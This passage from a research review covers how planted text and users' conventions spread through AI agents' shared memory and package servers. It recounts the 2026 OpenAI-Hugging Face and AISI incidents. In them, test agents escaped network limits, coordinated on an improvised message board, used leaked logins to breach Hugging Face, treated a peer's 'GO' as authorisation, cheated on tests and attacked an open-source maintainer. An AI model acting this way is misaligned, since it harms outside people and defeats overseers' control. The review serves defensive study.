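*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) examines what happens when agents trust each other's output. It lists 14 ways to attack a multi-agent system and tests each one on a system of six agents. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's architecture together reduced this to 4.2%. The attacks use links that the agents need for their work, so an operator has to make those links safer instead of cutting them.

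Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Mind Viruses*. They studied ideas that spread when one agent persuades another to adopt them and pass them on. In their first set-up, six agents worked on a coding project in a shared sandbox, and one had instructions to convert the others to some belief by private message. An agent counted as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated that belief at the end.

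The results depended heavily on the model and the belief. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more easily. In one run, a team of Haiku agents planned a project to translate whale sounds instead of coding. Even where the harmful idea spread, agents sent network requests to further it in only one trial in 20, though they more often wrote code to preserve or spread the message.

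The idea's spread also depended on which agents could message each other. When the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, few agents adopted the idea.

In the second set-up, each agent had its own isolated sandbox. Agents met in pairs, exchanged text messages and then lost their conversation history, so an idea survived only if an agent had written it into its own files. Separate sandboxes did not stop the spread, and some ideas were still passing from agent to agent after ten hops. Many of them changed as they spread. One message began as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology, but after passing through several agents it was about the Linux software in their sandbox.

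A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost totally immune to self-spreading ideas. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such ideas are a "real but currently limited risk", because they are fairly costly to construct, work on only some models and are easy to defend against. This is good evidence about agents that openly try to convert each other, but weaker evidence about false memories, because an agent that saves the wrong closing day for a bakery has no obvious reason to connect it with a warning about self-spreading ideas.

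### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. For a fleet, it is the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. In the simplest case,

R = n × p

where n is the number of other agents that read what an affected agent writes, and p is the chance that a given reader is affected and passes the text on. If R is above one, the text tends to reach more agents at each step until few unaffected ones remain. If R is below one, the spread tends to die out, after reaching 1/(1 − R) agents on average, including the first. Papadopoulos and colleagues put the same condition another way: an idea tends to spread exponentially if each agent interacts with more than 1/p others.

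Suppose eight of the wholesaler's agents read every note that a colleague adds to the customer database, and a planted instruction has a one-in-four chance of making each reader copy it into another record. R is then 8 × 0.25 = 2, so one affected agent leads to two more, then four, then eight. If the wholesaler shows each note only to the two agents that need it, R falls to 0.5, and the instruction affects two agents on average, including the first, before it stops spreading. The wholesaler could instead keep all eight readers and add a warning that lowers the chance of copying to one in 20, reducing R to 0.4.

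Limiting the number of readers is harder with email. If each message from an affected assistant had a one-in-five chance of compromising another assistant, as in the Enron test of Morris II, R would exceed one once it wrote to more than five unaffected assistants. Many office workers email that many people in a day. Filters and warnings, which lower p, are more practical for email.

An operator can estimate p by testing one agent in its sandbox, but n depends on which agents read which notes across the fleet. A model that looks safe in a test, with a p of 5%, could still spread planted text if each of its notes had more than 20 readers. Microsoft, which tested a live internal platform with over 100 agents, similarly warns that one agent's reliability does not predict how a network of agents will behave.

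*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that planted text can spread widely even among assistants with private memories and no way to contact each other. In its simulations, people exchanged ordinary files such as reports and asked their own assistants to read them or write new ones. An assistant that read the planted text saved it to memory and later put it into a file for someone else. In the larger simulations, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, the text reached 60–80% of the assistants, along chains of up to eight hops.

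The simulated groups had 3 to 12 members. In the least active groups, an assistant received an average of 1.2 files from other assistants, so more than 80% of those files would have had to pass the text on for R to exceed one. In the most active groups, the average was 4.6 files, and about 22% would have been enough. This calculation is rough because several files may come from the same assistant, but it shows how much more activity can raise the risk with the same model.

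Sandboxing each assistant would have helped against the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, because the attack relied on an outside service. Text copied from memory loses detail each time it passes to another assistant, as the ideas in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains did, so the attack had assistants send their new files to the service, which restored the full text. Strict limits on outgoing traffic would block the service, and the assistants would then have to copy the text unaided. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that many assistants lack such limits, and notes that OpenClaw can fetch pages from any public website by default. Private memories alone did not protect the group, because its members still shared files.

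Keeping R below one limits how far a text spreads from agent to agent, but not how many agents a single entry can mislead. In MINJA, the victim did not need to pass anything on, so the attack could work even with an R of zero. A false record in a customer database could mislead every agent that opened it for as long as it stayed there, and a filter for self-copying text would miss it. Records can also mislead agents without an attacker being involved, because a note that was correct for one user can lead to wrong answers for the next.

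## Wrong answers without an attacker: one user's convention in a shared memory

Suppose several people at a hospital share an agent that answers questions about patient records. One of them asks how many patients the hospital admitted last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent counts admissions over that period and saves the exchange in its memory. Later a colleague asks the same question but means the calendar year. The agent finds the saved exchange, counts the past 12 months again and gives a wrong number, which the colleague has no particular reason to doubt.

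Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use an example like this in *No Attacker Needed* to introduce what they call unintentional cross-user contamination. In MINJA, an attacker had to plant the false link between two patients. Here the first user's definition was reasonable, and the agent was right to follow it. The harm came later, when the agent applied that user's convention to someone else's question. A convention is a local rule for reading a term, presenting a result or doing a task.

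### Writing, reading and acting

Yang and colleagues describe the process with three functions. The write function, W, updates the shared state after the agent has served a user:

S⁺ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

Here S is the shared state beforehand, u is the user, x is the request, y is the agent's answer, and a is any action it took, such as a database query. S⁺ is the shared state afterwards. When a later user v makes a request q, the read function, R, selects the part of that state that the agent will see, z:

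z = R(S⁺, v, q)

The agent, f, then produces an answer y′ and actions a′ from the new request and the selection together:

(y′, a′) = f(v, q, z)

In the hospital example, W saved the question with its definition of "last year" and the code that did the count. R retrieved that record because the two questions were alike, and f reused it as a worked example. All three functions receive the user's identity, so a system could record whose convention it was and withhold it from other users. The clinical agent in the experiments instead ranked saved records only by how closely they resembled the new question.

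### The same task with and without the entry

To find out whether an entry caused an error, Yang and colleagues ran the later task twice, once from S, which lacks the first user's exchange, and once from S⁺, which includes it. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly from S, so a failure from S⁺ suggested that the added entry was the cause.

This comparison is very close to the private-copy test. If each user's sessions count as a separate agent, a private copy of the memory would have left the later user with S. Apart from chance variation in the model's output, private copies would have prevented every failure counted in the experiment. Testing the agent with one user at a time would not have revealed any of these failures.

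### Meaning, data transformation and procedure

Yang and colleagues sort conventions by what they change. In semantic contamination, a convention changes how the agent interprets a request. One clinical user, who was building a dashboard, asked for the five most frequent lab tests and wanted microbiology cultures included. The next person to ask for the top five got a list that included cultures. In a simulated Slack workspace, a user and the agent agreed that the general channel was only for official announcements. Someone else later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That was the general channel, but the agent posted the survey in a different one, which halved its reach.

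In transformation contamination, the agent interprets the question correctly but processes the data by another user's rule. In one example, a user asked the agent to report a patient's hospital visits only as "zero" or "nonzero" for an internal dashboard. When another user then asked how many visits a different patient had made, the agent answered "nonzero" instead of 1.

Procedural contamination changes how the agent does a task. For a review of how the hospital used its services, one user wanted the most frequent procedures, counting each patient once per procedure. When a later user wanted total occurrences, the agent still ranked procedures by number of patients. In Slack, the agent learned to skip messages containing links when counting a person's activity, assuming they were usually automated. It then left those messages out of a ranking that should have included every message.

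The categories overlap, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Counting each patient once is a procedure, but it could equally be a definition of "frequent". Whether the error is visible probably matters more to the person asking. "Nonzero" is a strange answer to "how many", whereas a ranking by patients looks like a ranking by occurrences.

### How often conventions carried over

The clinical tests used EHRAgent, which answers questions by writing database code. Its memory stores each past question with some background knowledge and the code that answered it. The records came from MIMIC-III and eICU, two public collections of intensive-care data. The Slack tests used the simulated workspace from MURMUR. Every agent ran on GPT-4o.

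Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions by hand, with 11 for MIMIC-III, 14 for eICU and 9 for Slack. They paired each with up to three later tasks on a related subject and ran each pair three times. The table shows the percentage of later runs that the first user's entry contaminated.

| Kind of convention | Slack | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 83.3 | 59.3 | 88.9 |
| Data transformation | 20.0 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
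| Procedure | 66.7 | 44.4 | 63.6 |
| All kinds | 57.4 | 59.6 | 70.7 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate for data transformation in Slack to the work done there. A rule about rounding can spoil a calculation, but a rule about formatting seldom makes a chat message wrong. This explanation is plausible, but six of the nine rates in the breakdown by kind come from only three conventions each, so a different choice of conventions could easily have changed the order of the rates.

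Most of the clinical failures were wrong answers, which are harder for a user to notice than a crash. Wrong answers made up 98% of failures in eICU. In MIMIC-III, 41% of failures produced no answer, because its database is more complicated and borrowed code was more likely to crash.

### Cleaning entries before saving them

Yang and colleagues also tested a defence in which GPT-4o rewrote each exchange before the system saved it to memory. The rewrite kept the basic request, the facts and the useful steps but removed personal preferences and local rules. If GPT-4o could not safely separate what to keep from what to remove, the system saved nothing from that exchange.

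Overall contamination fell from 57% to 6% in Slack, from 71% to 33% in eICU and from 60% to 41% in MIMIC-III. In Slack, a convention existed only as text in the conversation, so deleting the text removed it. In the clinical memory, the convention was also in the saved code. The cleaner removed "round to the nearest dollar" from the question but left the rounding command in the program, and the agent copied the program.

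The contamination left after cleaning depended partly on how much the agent relied on saved code. For data transformations, cleaning cut the contamination rate from 67% to 7% in eICU but only from 69% to 47% in MIMIC-III, although the conventions were similar. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of the queries combine at least three of them. These queries are hard to write from scratch, so the agent copied saved ones more often.

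Procedures were the hardest to remove. Their rate fell from 64% to 50% in eICU and from 44% to 41% in MIMIC-III. A better cleaner could find and delete a rounding rule, because it is a single command. A procedure may determine which tables the program joins, in what order, and what it counts, so no single line contains it.

Cleaning can also make the remaining contamination harder to recognise. It removed phrases such as "for our clinical dashboard", from which a careful agent or a human investigator could have inferred that the code served a special purpose. The cleaned record had an ordinary question and unusual code, with nothing to explain the mismatch.

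One failure that Yang and colleagues describe combined a user's convention with an ordinary bug. A user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed between the first and last readings, and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code instead subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. After the shared memory was cleaned, a later user who asked for the change got 26 when the correct answer was −1. A shared store of code can pass on bugs as well as conventions, and a filter for personal preferences is not designed to find bugs.

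Yang and colleagues suggest labelling each entry with its user, task and scope, rechecking it before reusing it for someone else, and writing new code from the cleaned question instead of copying the old program. Writing new code would address the weakness most directly, but it would lose much of the benefit of the memory, especially on databases as complicated as MIMIC-III.

### Why the rates are not forecasts

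These rates are a poor guide to how often contamination happens in a real office. Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks that resembled them. The clinical memory held five records, and the agent loaded four of them for each question, so it was almost certain to see the planted one. In a large memory, other records would compete for those four places, as harmless ones did in the MINJA experiments.

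In Slack, GPT-4o judged whether the agent's behaviour reflected the earlier convention, which is a lower bar than requiring a wrong result. In one case, a user liked summaries to end with an action item. A later user then got a summary with one nobody had requested, which is a nuisance but hardly a wrong answer.

The experiment shows that, in both kinds of shared memory, honest use alone caused errors that a private memory would have prevented. It leaves open whether models newer than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would make the same mistakes. It also used one agent serving many users, whereas a fleet has many agents reading one store.

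### Newer models and other people's logins

The closest follow-up, *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examined saved logins instead of conventions. A login is a similar kind of entry, correct for the person who supplied it and wrong for anyone else. The study tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, in AppWorld, a simulation of services such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, with a memory that mixed 763 logins from 99 users.

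When an agent searched this memory for a task, the five notes it loaded included someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps it needed. Loading the wrong login was evidently not enough to cause harm, because the two models tested this way rarely used it. When the notes stated logins as facts about the current user, Claude Sonnet 5 used someone else's login in none of 30 runs and DeepSeek Flash in 3 of 60. DeepSeek's count was 0 of 60 when the notes described earlier sessions and 8 of 60 when they read like the user's own records.

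So and colleagues then made the mistake much easier by replacing the user's login for one app with another person's, in a list whose heading presented it as the user's own records. Each of the seven models used the other person's login in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs, and changed that person's account in 4 to 15. In one run, an agent used the other person's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for, and the benchmark's automatic check marked the task as a success.

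Adding the owner's name to each note, with no other changes, reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. The name's position also mattered. When it was in a label at the end of each record, Grok 4.7 stopped using the wrong login altogether, but Claude Sonnet 5 still used it in 28 of 35 runs. Because naming the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse, So and colleagues recommend taking the name from an authenticated source.

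This suggests a partial explanation for the results in the hospital databases. "For our clinical dashboard" gives a purpose but doesn't identify who "our" refers to, and it might well include a later user from the same hospital. However, an owner's name might help less there than it did with logins, because colleagues often share a definition even though they shouldn't use each other's passwords.

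### Conditions that drop out of notes

An agent can also make a convention broader when it summarises it. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied this in recent models, mostly Claude models, that each served a single user. During a minor chore such as deleting an outdated file, the user told the agent that it did not need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote that the user did not want to be asked before actions such as deletions. Liang and colleagues rated 599 notes and found that 93% were broader than what the user had said.

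The agents later faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as a large payment to an unverified account. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet acted without it in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. Giving them the original conversation instead of a note usually lowered these rates, but they still ranged from 10% to 60%. Of the three functions, W can drop a condition from the record, and f can ignore a condition that the record still contains.

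Newer models were not consistently safer. In another experiment, agents first made several honest repairs to outdated software tests and wrote notes on how to do them. With those notes, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate on a coding benchmark rose from 29% to 74%, while that of Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, hardly changed.

These were single-agent failures because each agent had only its own user's memory. In a shared memory, though, a note that "the user" does not want to be asked could remove a safeguard for people who never agreed to that. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, proposes a rule against this, under which a write to a shared system could keep or narrow an entry's scope but never silently widen it.

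### From one shared agent to many

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of conventions passing between separate agents. Each user had a personal agent, and in one version of the system the agents could also read other users' preferences. Every preference was labeled with its owner, and agents were instructed not to let other people's preferences override their own user's.

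Some agents still followed another person's preference or convention instead of their own user's. One agent ordered a hot milk tea, as another customer had, although its own user's memory specified extra ice. It attributed the choice to its user's past preference. In a coding task, an agent gave a function name the letters that a colleague required and left out the ending that its own user required.

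Hu and colleagues confirmed such mix-ups in about 3.4% of the failed tasks where other users' preferences were in view, both in coding and in services such as food delivery and travel. The highest share was 10.7%, for Gemma 4 on coding. Because these are shares of failed tasks rather than of all tasks, they can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' rates. They may also be too low, because a language model did the screening and Hu and colleagues did not measure how many cases it missed. Even so, the results show that contamination can pass between separate agents through a shared store, and that labels and instructions do not entirely prevent it.

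Sharing more information can make agents easier to mislead in some tasks and harder in others. In *CoMemBench*, Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026) divided jobs among several agents and gave one of them a record that did not apply, such as an outdated version or a result about a different item. They scored only steps that succeeded without that record. When agents saw just the results they needed from each other, 97.1% of these steps still succeeded in tool-use jobs and 89.4% in coding jobs. When agents could see everyone's full context, the figures fell to 72.4% and 71.9%. But in document searches, full context raised the figure from 60.9% to 80.6%, perhaps because other documents helped the agent notice that the record did not fit.

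Agents that both read from and write to a store can also make an entry look better supported than it is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had six agents add claims to one store and then asked another agent to answer questions using only what the store contained. When the store held a false claim that nothing contradicted, that agent repeated it 97–99% of the time, even when running on Claude Opus 5. This is unsurprising, since the agent had no other source. Deciding which claims to admit was harder, because agents restated claims they had read in the store, and the restatements could pass for independent evidence. One user's definition of "last year" could likewise come to look like a house rule after a few agents had copied it into their notes.

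### Sharing lessons but not habits

Separating everyone's memory would prevent these errors but lose some of the benefit of sharing. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Who Remembers What?*, using five simulated users and seven agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. A separate memory for each combination of user and agent raised task success by 4.3 percentage points over having no memory, compared with 11.5 points for a single store shared by everyone.

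Agents using the common store rarely followed users' personal conventions. Each user had stated preferences for documents, such as a date format and an order of sections, and the agents had to remember them in later rounds. Agents with separate memories satisfied 80% of the checks, compared with 11–15% for agents with the common store, depending on what it could save, and 11% for agents with no memory.

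Wang and colleagues got both benefits by giving each entry one of four audiences: one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. This raised task success by 13–16 points and kept 80–90% of the preferences. When they deliberately gave agents the wrong user's entries, task success stayed about the same, but the agents passed only 21–33% of the preference checks. Lessons about how to do a task were useful to anyone, while conventions mostly helped the person who had stated them.

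The scheme can save a definition for one user or for everyone, but not for a group in between, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose everyone in one hospital department uses "last year" to mean the past 12 months. The system can save that definition for a single user, in which case colleagues will have to repeat it, or for the whole hospital, where it will mislead the other departments.

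## Test agents that found each other through shared software systems: the OpenAI and UK incidents of 2026

The shared memories in these experiments were meant to hold agents' notes. In 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left notes for each other on a server meant to supply software. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and wanted each to work alone in its own sandbox. In July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks later, test agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found each other through GitHub, a public website for sharing code.

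### Thousands of sandboxes and one package server

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. To pass, the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of attempts in early July. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them all use JFrog's package server, Artifactory, which OpenAI ran internally.

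Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that agents could see traces of what other agents had installed. The permissions they needed to install packages also let them leave entries others could read.

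About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents had budgets large enough to keep working for days, which gave them time to look for another way to pass.

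### The sequence of events

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note on Artifactory asking others for a missing file. Other agents begin to find and leave such notes, and the server becomes a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. |
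| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory. Staff who investigate an alert advise that the test can continue. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity brings Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board. |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes. Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards. |
| 9 July | Agents take over a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service. |
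| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed online and posts them on the board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data and code. Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face and then the public. |

OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) lists the four steps OpenAI presented in the talk. An agent with an impossible task left stray files on the server while looking for a way onto the internet. Another agent noticed such files and asked for help, others replied with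 methods that worked, and eventually an agent used one to reach Hugging Face.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, summarises Hugging Face's timeline, which begins on 9 July and contains about 17,600 actions. Both companies date the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. They differ by several hours on when the agents first took control of an outside sandbox on 9 July, but the difference matters little here.

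OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That realisation came more than two months after the first notes in May.

### Why clearing the board did not work

Some OpenAI staff knew about the first board before the company erased it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using it. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or its importance.

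Those leaders had evidence of a break-in and responded to it as a break-in. They took the server offline, removed the login all the agents shared, blocked the functions the agents had misused, and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuilt server was harder to take over, but thousands of agents still used it and could leave entries on it.

METR traced the main new board to an agent that had discovered it could create entries on the server. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, the agent used an entry to ask for help. It did not know that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Agents had the same idea independently within hours, which suggests that deleting any one board would have achieved little.

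The first board may also have had a lasting effect on the research model that rebuilding the server could not undo. OpenAI trained the model while the board existed, and training sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the model, serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common. OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a side effect of teaching agents to collaborate with an approved tool.

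On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the rebuilt server, and used them to regain administrator control. The material had outlasted the earlier agents, so the two groups didn't need to be active at the same time. An ordinary database could pass on a leaked password in the same way.

### What single agents did and what the board added

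Individual agents could commit serious misconduct without the board. An agent that left a stray file on the server on 8 May was acting alone when it tried to get onto the internet. On 13 May, another agent, which did have internet access, failed to find a file it needed and tried a Hugging Face login that someone had exposed online. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes.

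The board let agents use each other's discoveries. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that started the board met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It sent its notes to the newcomer, which then coordinated hundreds of other agents. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

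Some agents also volunteered to disable their own test programs to see what would happen, which would probably make them fail but might help others pass. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. An agent working alone would have gained nothing from disabling its own test program.

The attack on Hugging Face followed the same pattern. The first board user asked whether anyone had Hugging Face logins, and another agent found some and posted them. On 11 July, the second agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. A third agent repeated the attack and posted its version, and hundreds of others left their earlier projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

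With hundreds of readers, a request on the board could have a reproduction number above one even if each reader was unlikely to pass it on.

The agents did not need anything from Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they got the answers. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. The agents spread this mistaken belief through the board along with working methods, much as agents that share a memory can repeat a false claim until it looks well supported.

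### Other agents' approval as a reason to continue

Published extracts from the agents' reasoning show that they sometimes set aside their doubts because of messages from other agents. In one case from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent was preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems. It reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second agent was only taking the test too.

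*AI Safety* (2026) quotes a similar case, in which an agent recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond its task but cited another agent's actions to justify its own. METR found that agents commonly knew the attack was out of scope. They joined because they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

This resembles prompt injection, since agents followed text that they should have treated as information. However, the text came from other agents with similar goals, not from an outsider. A filter designed to catch instructions from hostile outsiders might well have missed a message from a fellow agent saying "GO".

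Some agents refused to take part, including one that described the activity on the board as "clearly unethical." When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and asked the others to approve or veto the idea, another told it not to. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These objections did not stop the attack, because agents that left the board no longer voiced their doubts there, while the methods remained available to the others.

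### An unusual group of agents

The 90% participation rate is a poor guide to how ordinary office agents would behave. Most agents found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. The 700 attackers were a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests.

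To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had also run them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests and without the instructions that its products give them. When OpenAI later restored the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. That fits Papadopoulos and colleagues' finding that a brief warning can stop most ideas from spreading between agents. But according to METR, neither model had been trained to comply with every request.

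OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning, but it did not run on these tests. The company estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI had improved that version after learning what to look for. Staff had also received a relevant alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so earlier detection might not have prevented the breach.

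METR's investigation had limits too. OpenAI restricted it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records METR examined dated from 7 July or later. METR did not assess how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they made mistakes and sometimes described misconduct too charitably. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

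### Private package servers

With a private copy of Artifactory, each agent could still have installed software, but it would not have seen other agents' entries. There would have been no board on the server, and so no coordinator, no "GO" and no posted logins. The agents would still have had impossible tasks and a tendency to cheat. Each copy would have had the same flaws, so an agent could still have used its own to reach the internet.

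A lone agent might therefore have attacked Hugging Face, but an attack by 700 agents depended on sharing. METR judges that the group reached milestones in its cheating research that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. It makes no separate estimate for the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that found the logins and the first way in was clearly capable, but it was working on a request from the board, and other agents then built on its success.

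Slocum and colleagues' reproduction helps separate these parts. They built simplified versions of the four steps and placed one real agent in each, with software simulating any other agents needed. The first step needed no other agent, and the open model GLM 5.2 tried to get past the network restrictions in all 64 runs. It expressed reservations about making up data in 47 runs, but about hacking in only two. A developer could have discovered this tendency by testing a single agent.

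The models tested asked other agents for help much less often. Such requests became far more common when the researchers added a line telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate. The next step, sharing a working method, depended on how much attention an agent paid to the others. GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents in only 2% of runs, even when there were obvious signs of them. The newer GLM 5.3 did so in 92% of runs and often went on to share what it had found.

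In the last step, the board already contained a way onto the internet, and agents attacked systems outside their task at very high rates. This shows that agents would use other agents' findings, but not whether they could have attacked those systems without them. The simulations also gave agents fewer options than the real environment did, which may have made misconduct more likely.

A more direct way to test a suspected cause is to rebuild an incident with and without it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) does this for reported failures of AI agents. One case comes from Replit, a coding platform whose agent deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuilt incident, current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions when the agent's software tests used the live database, and in none of 15 sessions when the tests used a temporary one.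 This is close to a private-copy test, except that the database was shared with a live website and not with other agents.

Separate package servers would not have stopped all contact between the agents. METR found that they also exchanged some files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. Once an agent reaches the internet, any website where it can post may become a shared system.

### AISI's test agents on GitHub

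AISI tests the hacking abilities of new models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it tested seven models on two ranges in a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

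In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment. AISI's investigations found no resulting real-world harm.

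The agents did not need to escape a sandbox to do any of this, because AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. The agents ran in virtual machines that kept them away from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all, and thought attacks on real targets were to be expected with the classifiers also off.

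The runs were supposed to be independent, but several happened at the same time and all could reach GitHub. One agent left public messages there offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. NeuralTrust, a security vendor that summarised AISI's technical report, adds that an agent had left the access key for its GitHub account in a public place. Some of the agents that found it thought they had discovered a competitor, while others recognised another instance of themselves. One wrote informal rules for sharing the account.

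AISI could not erase this shared state itself, as OpenAI had done with Artifactory, because GitHub belongs to another company. It had to ask GitHub to help remove what the agents had left and to contact the people they had approached. An organisation that gives its agents internet access may not know which public sites they use to communicate, let alone control those sites.

### What remains with a private copy of GitHub

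If the first agent had used a private copy of GitHub, later agents would not have found its accounts, files or messages. But AISI attributes the unsanctioned actions mainly to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and that agent did not need help from others to attack the open-source project. As with the gym booking, a private copy would have protected the people affected but would not have corrected the agent's behaviour.

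AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports treating the attack as a single-agent failure. The researchers replayed the incident from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, with another program simulating the internet so that nobody was at risk. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

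When the researchers asked the model directly, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person once the summary included about four of these edits. Its answers therefore did not reliably predict what it would do during a task. Six of the seven models tested this way often kept attacking in situations where they answered, when asked, that doing so would cause harm.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for deciding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file meant for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that it could mislead software that monitors a model's thoughts, because the reasoning makes the attack look acceptable.

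The replays began after the agent had chosen its plan, so they do not show how often an agent would come up with that plan on its own. But in a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, other models attacked outsiders in a similar way. AISI is sharing the original records with METR for an independent review.

The difficulty of the task was again part of the explanation. In some runs, AISI had set up the instructions incorrectly, so the agent believed it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because it had not previously been clear that such instructions were necessary.

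### Repairs and official inquiries

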